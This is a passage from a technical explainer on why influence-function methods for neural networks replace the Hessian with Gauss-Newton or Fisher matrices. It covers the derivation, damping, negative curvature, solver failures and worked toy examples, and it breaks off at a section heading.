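# Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices in place of the Hessian in influence functions

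## What does an influence estimate compute, and why does it need a curvature matrix?

An influence function estimates how a trained machine-learning model would change if one of its training examples counted for more or less during training. Measuring this directly requires changing the example's weight and retraining the model, with a full training run for every example of interest. An influence function avoids retraining by combining the gradient of the example's loss, the gradient of the model output under study, and the inverse of a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. In the textbook formula, that matrix is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For deep neural networks, almost every practical method inverts a different matrix, usually the Gauss-Newton matrix or some form of the Fisher information. This substitution affects both the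 estimates and how they should be interpreted.

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how far a single observation can move a fitted model. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on robust estimation and Dennis Cook's work on regression diagnostics are the usual starting points. Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

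### The formula and its derivation

A model has parameters $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$, and training looks for parameters that make the average over all $n$ training examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient of a loss, $\nabla\ell$, lists its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of $L$, and it records how the slopes change as the parameters move. Like any symmetric matrix, $H$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by $H$ scales it by a number, its eigenvalue, which is the curvature of $L$ in that direction. The loss curves steeply upwards where the eigenvalue is large and positive, barely curves where it is near zero, and curves downwards where it is negative.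 A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues, and positive definite if all its eigenvalues are strictly positive. A positive definite matrix always has an inverse.

Now take an amount $\epsilon$ of weight off one training example $z_m$ and ask where the minimum goes:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta).$$

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call this the response function in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* It gives the ordinary trained parameters $\theta^\star$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and by $\epsilon = 1/n$ the example no longer contributes to the sum.

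At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\big[\nabla^2 L - \epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_m)\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla\ell(z_m,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0,$$

and at $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the brackets vanishes, which leaves

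$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

This is where the inverse Hessian comes from. Removing the example moves the parameters by roughly $1/n$ times this vector.

A parameter shift in a large model is hard to read, so practitioners translate it into its effect on some quantity $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on a test image or on a particular sentence. The example or output in question is the query. By the chain rule, removing $z_m$ changes $f$ by about

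$$f(\theta_{-m}) - f(\theta^\star) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The influence score is this expression without the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every example and leaves their order alone. In general form,

$$\text{score}(z_m) = \nabla f^\top\, C^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_m),$$

where $C$ is the curvature matrix: the Hessian, or whatever takes its place.

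Papers disagree on the sign of the influence score. From here on, the score has a plus sign and predicts the effect of removing the example. If $f$ is the query's loss, a positive score means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example helps. Koh and Liang, like Grosse and colleagues, differentiate with respect to weight added to the example, which puts a minus sign in front. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the plus sign and attributes the difference to this choice. The meaning of the sign also reverses when $f$ is a quantity that should be high in a good model, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

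The derivation assumes that $L$ has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that $H$ is positive definite there. Under these conditions, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $\theta(\epsilon)$ is differentiable near $\epsilon = 0$. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights meets all three conditions, but neural networks usually do not, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

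### A worked example with four points

Linear regression is a good test of the formula because the effect of removing a point can be computed exactly. We fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to the four points (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 1.5), with half the squared error as the loss. The best slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 15/25 = 0.6$. The first three points lie on the line with slope 1, and the fourth lowers the fitted slope.

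Removing the fourth point would raise the slope by 0.4, to exactly 1. The prediction at $x = 4$ is 2.4 and the label is 1.5, so the example's gradient is $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$. The Hessian of the average loss is $25/4$. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by $n = 4$ gives an influence estimate of 0.144, which has the right sign but is just over a third of the actual change.

| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Actual change |
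|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.04 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| (2, 2), one copy | 0.16 | −0.064 | −0.076 |
| (4, 1.5) | 0.64 | +0.144 | +0.400 |

The leverage of a point measures how far its inputs lie from the bulk of the data. Here it is $x_i^2/\sum x^2$, and with several inputs it is $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where the rows of $X$ are the input vectors. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that the exact change equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - h_i$. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use that identity to dispute the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. The estimate is always too small, by a factor that depends on the point's leverage, so it can rank the wrong example first. They prove that this happens for some choices of labels.

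The error arises because the estimate uses a Hessian that still includes the point whose removal it is meant to predict. Removing the fourth point from the Hessian as well reduces $\sum x^2$ from 25 to 9 and gives $3.6/9 = 0.4$, which is exactly right. This corrected calculation is a single Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explain that it is rarely used for large models because every removal needs its own inverse, whereas an influence function reuses one inverse for all of them. They also compare the two methods in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, when $d$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$. For the removal of one random example, the Newton step differs from the retrained parameters by about $d/n^2$ and the influence estimate by about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both errors are small when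 examples far outnumber parameters. In linear regression the leverages add up to $d$, so the average point has leverage $d/n$ and the influence estimate is far off only for unusual points.

### What the inverse adds to gradient similarity

Multiplying the two gradients directly gives gradient similarity, which is the case where the curvature matrix is the identity. The product is positive when a small training step on $z_m$ also lowers the query's loss. Several attribution methods use only this product. But it describes one isolated step and does not account for how the other training examples would affect the parameters once $z_m$ was removed.

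The inverse supplies that response. Write the query gradient's components along the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix as $a_k$, the training gradient's as $b_k$, and the eigenvalues as $\lambda_k$. Then

$$\text{score}(z_m) = \sum_k \frac{a_k\, b_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

An influence estimate weights each direction in parameter space by the inverse of its curvature. Where the curvature is high, a small move of the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, so removing one example changes the parameters little. Where it is low, the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, and one example can shift them a long way. Koh and Liang call this constraint the "resistance" of the other training points. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) finds the same pattern for linear models with about as many parameters as examples. Its expression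 uses the Hessian of the remaining data, and perturbations along the flattest directions move the estimate most.

Accounting for curvature can change the sign of an influence estimate. Suppose two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.01, the training gradient is (1, 0.1), and the query gradient is (1, −0.1). Gradient similarity is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, so the example looks helpful. The influence score is $1/10 - 0.01/0.01 = -0.9$, so the example looks harmful. The gradients disagree only slightly, but in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain.

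Koh and Liang found the same effect on real images, with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the product of two images' pixels cannot be negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 was therefore rated helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 harmful. Including the inverse Hessian changed the rating of many training 7s to harmful. Influence also depends on the size of the training gradient, which is almost zero for an example that the model already fits well. Such an example has little influence, however much it resembles the query.

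The usual way to compute the score is to solve one linear system per query for the vector $C^{-1}\nabla f$, then take its dot product with each training gradient. This avoids explicitly inverting the Hessian, which has $d^2$ entries for a model with $d$ parameters and takes on the order of $d^3$ operations to invert. The curvature matrix $C$ enters only through the linear solve, so it is easy to replace without changing the rest of the method.

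### Damping

Dividing by eigenvalues is risky when some are close to zero, and the derivation fails when some are zero or negative. The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive multiple of the identity, $\lambda I$, to the curvature matrix before inverting it. This raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so the damped matrix is positive definite if $\lambda$ exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

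Damping barely changes the influence of directions with curvature far above $\lambda$. It treats directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ as if their curvature were about $\lambda$, which shrinks their influence. In the two-direction case, damping of 1 changes the score from −0.9 to $1/11 - 0.01/1.01 \approx 0.08$, and the example looks helpful again. With very heavy damping, the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the ranking becomes that of gradient similarity.

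Damping serves as a numerical safeguard, but it also changes what an influence estimate predicts. Bae and colleagues point out that it amounts to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^\star\|^2$ to the objective that defines the response function. The penalty has zero gradient at $\theta^\star$ and second derivative $\lambda I$, so in the derivation above it only adds $\lambda I$ to the Hessian. A damped score therefore predicts the result of retraining with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer to those values.

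### Checking estimates by retraining

The obvious way to test an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and measuring the change in the query. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of images of the ten handwritten digits. Across the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one misclassified test image, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

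The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the 100 most influential images and because each retraining run started from the already trained parameters and went on for 30,000 steps, which favours an estimate built around those parameters. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found good agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network.

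Leave-one-out retraining is also a noisy way to check an influence score. Removing one example among many thousands changes a network very little, while a new random initialisation or a different batch order can change it more. A mismatch between the score and the retraining result may therefore come as much from noise in the retraining as from error in the score.

Most recent experiments remove many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a now common measure for them, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). One draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set, trains a model on each and records the query's value. One also predicts each value by adding the scores of individual examples. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements across the subsets, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means that the scores put the subsets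 in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the predicted and measured orders are uncorrelated. *TRAK* adds the scores of the examples kept in each subset. With the plus sign fixed above and the query's loss as $f$, one instead adds the scores of the examples left out, because their sum predicts the rise in loss.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used a training set of only 1,617 small images of digits. For each network configuration, they drew 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained 50 networks per subset with different random seeds to average out the noise. This careful approach required 5,000 training runs per configuration, which explains why the cleanest comparisons of curvature matrices come from very small networks.

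The LDS uses ranks, so it does not penalize a method that underestimates every effect by the same factor, and two curvature matrices that differ only by a constant multiple get the same value. It also assumes that effects add up, which Hu and colleagues dispute. In the four-point example, removing one copy of (2, 2) changes the slope by −0.076, but removing both changes it by −0.188, more than twice as much, because the remaining copy still holds the slope up when only one is removed. Summed influence scores give −0.128. Random halves of a dataset will seldom omit a whole cluster of near-duplicates while keeping everything else, so a method can have a high LDS and still make large errors on the groups of examples that an investigator might most want to remove.

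## Why can the Hessian of a trained network not simply be inverted?

The influence formula needs a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. In a trained network, many eigenvalues are close to zero because the data do not determine all the parameters, and some are negative because training stopped away from a minimum. The matrix is also far too large to store. Damping adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue, which moves the near-zero ones away from zero but also changes the influence estimates. It makes the negative eigenvalues positive only if the constant is large enough, and it does not reduce the size of the matrix.

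### Flat directions

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, and train it on the single example $x = 1$ with target 0.7 and half the squared error as the loss. Any two weights whose product is 0.7 fit the example perfectly, so the minima form a curve. At $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.7$ the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.49 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.49 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction that runs along the curve. This matrix has no inverse, and the question behind it has no single answer either: a whole curve of parameters minimises the loss, so "where does the minimum go?" is undefined. Grosse and colleagues count this as one of two conceptual problems with applying the classical formula to modern networks. The other is that training rarely runs to convergence.

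Large networks have many flat directions. Once a network with a single output fits all its examples exactly, each example curves the loss along only one direction, the gradient of the network's output on that example. With $n$ examples, the loss therefore curves along at most $n$ independent directions, so if the network has $d$ parameters, at least $d - n$ of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) gives this argument and reports exact spectra for small networks, including one with about 5,000 parameters. Almost all the eigenvalues were near zero, and a handful were large. In classifiers trained on synthetic clusters of points, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports a spectrum of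 the same shape for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters trained on only 50,000 examples.

The Hessian of a language model has a long tail of small eigenvalues. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and measured its Hessian's eigenvalues over about six orders of magnitude. In the tail, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as $i^{-0.65}$. This decline is so gradual that there is no obvious cut-off between directions that the data determine and directions that they leave free.

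Damping sets the effective curvature of a nearly flat direction, so halving the damping doubles that direction's contribution to the score. The weight of these directions therefore depends on the practitioner's choice of damping and hardly at all on the measured curvature. Hong and colleagues, who found the Hessian ill-conditioned even for simple models, replaced damping with a pseudo-inverse that used an eigenvalue cut-off of $10^{-4}$. This requires a full eigendecomposition, which is feasible only for very small networks, and the practitioner must still choose the cut-off.

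### Negative curvature

Now suppose that training of the two-weight network stops early, at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. The output is 0.2, the error is −0.5, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.1, −0.5). The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 1.09 and −0.046. The off-diagonal entry is the product of the weights, 0.2, plus the error, −0.5. The determinant is −0.05, so one eigenvalue must be negative, and the loss curves downwards along its eigenvector.

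The inverse exists here, but along directions of negative curvature it gives a parameter change that training would not make. The derivation follows a point where the gradient is zero as the weight of an example changes. That point is a minimum along a direction that curves upwards and a maximum along one that curves downwards, and adding the same slope moves the two in opposite directions. For $c > 0$, adding $s\theta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$ moves its minimum from $0$ to $-s/c$, while adding it to $-\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$ moves its maximum from $0$ to $+s/c$. Training goes downhill, so it would never follow the maximum.

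With damping, the sum over eigenvectors that gives the score becomes

$$\text{score}(z_m) = \sum_k \frac{a_k\, b_k}{\lambda_k + \lambda},$$

so each direction counts in proportion to $1/(\lambda_k + \lambda)$. For a negative $\lambda_k$, everything depends on how it compares with the damping. If the damping is smaller than $|\lambda_k|$, the direction enters with the wrong sign. If the two nearly cancel, its contribution is enormous, and a tiny change in the damping flips it from one extreme to the other. Only when the damping exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue do all directions have the right sign.

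Each of these cases occurs in the early-stopped network. When the query is the training example itself, the score predicts how much worse the model would do on that example if it had not trained on it. This score should be positive, and it is for every positive definite curvature matrix.

| Damping | From the direction with eigenvalue 1.09 | From the direction with eigenvalue −0.046 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
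| 0 | 0.19 | −1.19 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | −1.52 | −1.33 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | −9.06 | −8.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 13.82 | 14.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The score jumps from −8.9 to +14.0 when damping increases from 0.04 to 0.05, although the well-curved direction contributes 0.18 in both cases. A little damping is worse than none, because it moves the negative eigenvalue closer to zero. At 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their convolutional network, the score has the wrong sign and is larger in magnitude than with no damping.

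*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) still uses a fixed damping of 0.01, which it adds to a Hessian that it acknowledges need not be positive definite. For large models, the method uses only the last layer's Hessian, which makes the small value easier to defend. The outputs of an ordinary linear last layer are linear in its weights, so with a convex loss that block of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The Hessian of all the layers together can have negative eigenvalues, and the safe damping value depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which few practitioners measure.

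Damping above the threshold can still give an unreliable score. Damping of 0.05 gives every direction the right sign, but the score of 14.0 comes almost entirely from the direction in which the Hessian is least reliable. Damping well above the threshold brings the score down to a moderate size, but heavy damping always moves the ranking towards gradient similarity. One large negative eigenvalue can therefore require enough damping to remove much of the curvature information that was the reason for using the inverse.

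### How much negative curvature trained networks have

The size of the negative eigenvalues after training therefore matters. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) tracked the whole spectrum during the training of image classifiers, most with over ten million parameters. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at initialisation but disappeared within the first 1% of training steps.

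Sagun and colleagues found that the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues after training had stopped making progress, though they were much smaller than the large positive ones. Negative eigenvalues also persisted in VGG11 after hundreds of epochs, with two reductions of the learning rate and an initial rate selected from 100 candidates, so careless training is probably not the cause. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) connects them to the remaining training loss. In its experiment, training continued from a minimum with various batch sizes and learning rates, so that the network settled at different losses. The sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the loss. According to this explanation, directions that are flat at the minimum curve slightly downwards when training noise keeps the parameters a short distance away from it.

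That is a problem for language models, whose training loss never comes near zero. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of their transformer at every checkpoint they measured, including the last. When they rescaled the Hessian by Adam, the optimiser that trained the model, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first-layer weights of the multilayer perceptron blocks, which they tentatively attribute to neurons that almost never activate. The influence formula uses the Hessian without this rescaling, so the size comparison does not directly apply to it.

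Evidence from the largest models is limited. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They report "extremely large negative eigenvalues" but call the result only indicative. They used ten steps of the Lanczos method, which approximates a spectrum from repeated matrix-vector products, and used text from WikiText-2 because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The model may not be near a minimum of the loss on text it was not trained to fit, so the Hessian of its training loss may lack some of this negative curvature.

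The share of negative curvature also depends on how much data is used to estimate the Hessian. For the language models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), it rose as the sample shrank from 1% of the training data to 0.1% and then 0.01%. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, which suggests that the effect fades once the sample is large. An influence estimate that samples its Hessian from a few small batches may therefore face more negative curvature than the full training loss has. *Compute-Optimal LLMs* shifts the whole spectrum up by the size of the most negative eigenvalue. This is enough to compute the trace of a matrix square root, which is what the paper uses, but it leaves one eigenvalue at zero, so inverting the matrix for an influence function would require a larger shift.

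### Size, and what iterative solvers do

The Hessian of Koh and Liang's logistic regression has about 61 million entries and fits easily in a computer's memory. The Hessian of a network with 600 million parameters has $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, which take up about 1.4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Forming a Hessian takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations for $n$ training examples and $d$ parameters, even before inverting it (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The Gauss-Newton matrix has the same dimensions, so using it instead does not solve the problem of size.

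Iterative solvers avoid storing the matrix because they need only its product with a vector, $Hv$. One way to obtain the product is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and take the difference:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Granziol and Juarev use this method on models split across many processors, where each product takes roughly as much computation as two gradient evaluations. A solver then combines many of these products to approximate $H^{-1}v$. The two solvers that matter most for influence functions, LiSSA and conjugate gradients, both assume a positive definite matrix.

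LiSSA, which Koh and Liang adopted because it works with small batches of data, repeats the update

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(H + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha(\lambda_k + \lambda)$. If this factor lies between 0 and 1 the error dies away, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches the damped solution. In a nearly flat direction the factor is barely below 1: with $\alpha = 0.5$ and damping of 0.001, it takes about 2,000 steps to reduce the error to a third. In a direction where the damping does not outweigh the negative curvature, the factor is greater than 1 and the error grows at every step. For the early-stopped two-weight network without damping, the same step size multiplies the error by about 1.023 each time, which makes it several billion times larger after 1,000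 steps. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), which simulates a similar iteration, therefore chooses the damping and step size together so that every factor stays below 1 in absolute value.

Conjugate gradients fail less visibly. The method solves $Hx = v$ by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x - v^\top x$ along one search direction at a time. If $H$ is positive definite, the minimum of this function is the solution. If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, the function is a saddle with no minimum. Many implementations stop when they meet a search direction of negative curvature and return their current estimate. On the two-weight network, the first step gives a score of +0.31 and the second search direction has negative curvature. A solver that stops there returns the positive score, which looks plausible only because it leaves out the step along that second direction.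 A solver that takes the step reaches the exact solution of the undamped system, which gives a score of −1.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, ran into this at scale while choosing a curvature matrix for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their influence scores covered about 600 million parameters. Conjugate gradients on the raw Hessian, which they describe as strongly indefinite, repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early. The scores also depended heavily on how many iterations they allowed:

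| Iterations allowed | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 3.31 |

The ten training examples ranked most influential after 10 solver iterations were all different from the ten after 160. Someone using these scores to find the source of a model's behaviour would have examined different data depending on the number of iterations. Yao and colleagues did not check the lists against retraining, so the result shows that the estimate is unstable but not whether either list is right.

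They also tried the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, but even with substantial damping, the solver did not reliably reduce the error in the linear system. Removing negative curvature does not remove the flat directions or make the problem smaller, so practical methods approximate the replacement matrix as well.

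## What is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and what does it leave out?

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the sum of two terms, $H = G + R$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ captures the curvature of the loss function with respect to the network's outputs. It leaves out the residual term $R$, which comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For the usual losses, all negative curvature comes from $R$.

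### Splitting the Hessian

Take one training example with input $x$ and label $y$. The network turns $x$ into a vector of outputs $u$, which depends on the parameters $\theta$, and a function $\phi(u, y)$ turns the outputs into a loss. Let $g_j = \partial\phi/\partial u_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to output $j$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to parameter $\theta_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_a} = \sum_j g_j\,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial\theta_a}.$$

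Both factors change when another parameter $\theta_b$ moves, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial\theta_b} = \sum_{j,l} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial u_j\,\partial u_l}\,\frac{\partial u_l}{\partial\theta_b} \;+\; \sum_j g_j\,\frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial\theta_b}.$$

In the first sum, moving $\theta_b$ changes the outputs, which changes the slopes $g_j$. In the second, the slopes $g_j$ stay fixed, but the outputs become more or less sensitive to $\theta_a$. Averaging over the $n$ training examples gives

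$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top\,(\nabla_u^2\phi_i)\,J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j g_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta^2 u_{ij}}_{R}.$$

The output Jacobian $J_i$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The output Hessian $\nabla_u^2\phi_i$ has one row and one column per output, so it is much smaller than $H$. Computing $G$ requires only first derivatives of the network, while computing $R$ requires second derivatives of every output with respect to every pair of parameters.

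### Why $G$ has no negative eigenvalues

If the loss is convex in the outputs, its output Hessian is positive semidefinite. For any direction $v$ in parameter space,

$$v^\top G v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (J_i v)^\top\,(\nabla_u^2\phi_i)\,(J_i v) \;\ge\; 0,$$

because $J_i v$ is just a vector of output changes. The proof does not need training to have converged, so $G$ is positive semidefinite at every point in parameter space.

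The two most common losses both qualify. For half the squared error, $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$, the output Hessian is the identity and $G$ is the average of $J_i^\top J_i$. For classification, the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities $p_j = e^{u_j}/\sum_l e^{u_l}$, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its output Hessian is

$$\nabla_u^2\phi = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

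For any vector $w$, $w^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)w = \sum_j p_j w_j^2 - (\sum_j p_j w_j)^2$. This is the variance of $w_j$ when class $j$ has probability $p_j$, so it cannot be negative. It is zero when all the $w_j$ are equal, since adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. Neither output Hessian depends on the label, which connects $G$ to the Fisher information.

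Damping is much easier to choose for $G$ than for the Hessian, because $G$ is positive semidefinite and any positive damping makes it invertible. For the Hessian, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) has to assume that the damping exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue.

$G$ has zero eigenvalues, usually a great many. As in the earlier count at a perfect fit, it has at most one curved direction per example and output, but for $G$ this holds throughout training. Exactly flat directions contribute nothing to an influence score. With squared error, moving along a flat direction changes no training prediction to first order, so every training gradient $J_i^\top g_i$ is perpendicular to it. With softmax cross-entropy, the move may shift all of an example's outputs by the same constant, but this leaves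 the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients are again perpendicular. According to $G$, removing an example therefore never moves the parameters along an exactly flat direction, whatever the damping. Nearly flat directions remain sensitive to the choice of damping.

### The Hessian of a linearised network

$G$ is also the exact Hessian of a simpler model. Replace the network by its tangent at the current parameters $\theta_0$,

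$$\tilde u(\theta) = u(\theta_0) + J\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

and leave the loss function alone. The outputs are now linear in the parameters, so their second derivatives vanish and with them $R$. At $\theta_0$ the linearised model has the same outputs, loss and gradient as the network, and its Hessian is $G$. An influence estimate that uses $G$ therefore treats the network as if its outputs responded to the parameters along straight lines.

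Carl Friedrich Gauss used this linearisation for least squares in his 1809 book on the orbits of celestial bodies. The method linearises the predictions, solves the resulting linear problem and repeats from the new point. *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent* (Schraudolph, 2002) showed how to multiply $G$ by a vector with computation that grows linearly with the number of parameters. The calculation passes the vector forward through the linearised network, multiplies the result by the output Hessian and sends it back by ordinary backpropagation. The paper also extended the matrix from squared error to any loss convex in the outputs.

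Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, then used $G$ to train deep autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Each training step solved a linear system with conjugate gradients, which is guaranteed to work with $G$ for any positive damping. On every problem tested, $G$ gave much better search directions than the Hessian, even where Martens found no negative curvature. Products with $G$ also took about half the memory and ran nearly twice as fast. Mizutani and Dreyfus (2008) had argued that training should exploit negative curvature, but Martens did not find this worthwhile.

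These reasons to prefer $G$ for training carry over only partly to influence functions. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, Martens (2014) speculates that $G$ does so well because an optimiser that takes long steps should not rely on negative curvature. Such curvature cannot continue for long in any direction, because the loss is convex in the outputs and bounded below. But the influence formula is a derivative, so it describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change in the weight of one example. For a small enough move, the Hessian gives the right curvature, even when it is negative.

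Another of Martens's arguments applies better to influence functions, because influence methods for large models also estimate curvature from samples. Every example adds a positive semidefinite term to $G$, so the terms cannot cancel, and a sample of the training data should give a steadier estimate of $G$ than of $H$. But Hong and colleagues point out that $R$ can contribute positive as well as negative curvature, and that dropping it may discard information that matters for influence even if it matters little for training.

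### The two-weight network again

The early-stopped network with output $w_2 w_1 x$ shows both effects. At $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.2$ and $x = 1$, the error is −0.5 and the output Jacobian is $J = (w_2, w_1) = (0.2, 1)$. The only non-zero second derivative of the output is the mixed one, which equals 1. Hence

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

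and their sum is the Hessian found earlier. $G$ has eigenvalues 1.04 and 0, and $R$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. Along the eigenvector in which the Hessian curves downwards, $G$ contributes 0.219 and $R$ contributes −0.265, which leaves −0.046.

With $G$ as the curvature matrix, the training example's influence on its own loss hardly depends on the damping:

| Damping | Score with the Hessian | Score with the Gauss-Newton matrix |
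|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.33 | 0.248 |
| 0.04 | −8.88 | 0.241 |
| 0.05 | 14.00 | 0.239 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.127 |

The training gradient, (−0.1, −0.5), is a multiple of $J$, so it lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.04. The score is $0.26/(1.04 + \lambda)$, which is positive for every damping $\lambda$, changes slowly when $\lambda$ is small, and no longer jumps between $\lambda = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 0.05$.

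A stable score can still be wrong, because dropping $R$ removes positive curvature as well as the negative eigenvalue. Along the direction (1, −0.2), which leaves the prediction unchanged to first order, $G$ has no curvature, but the Hessian has curvature of 0.19, all of it from $R$. $G$ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the Hessian.

### When the residual term is small

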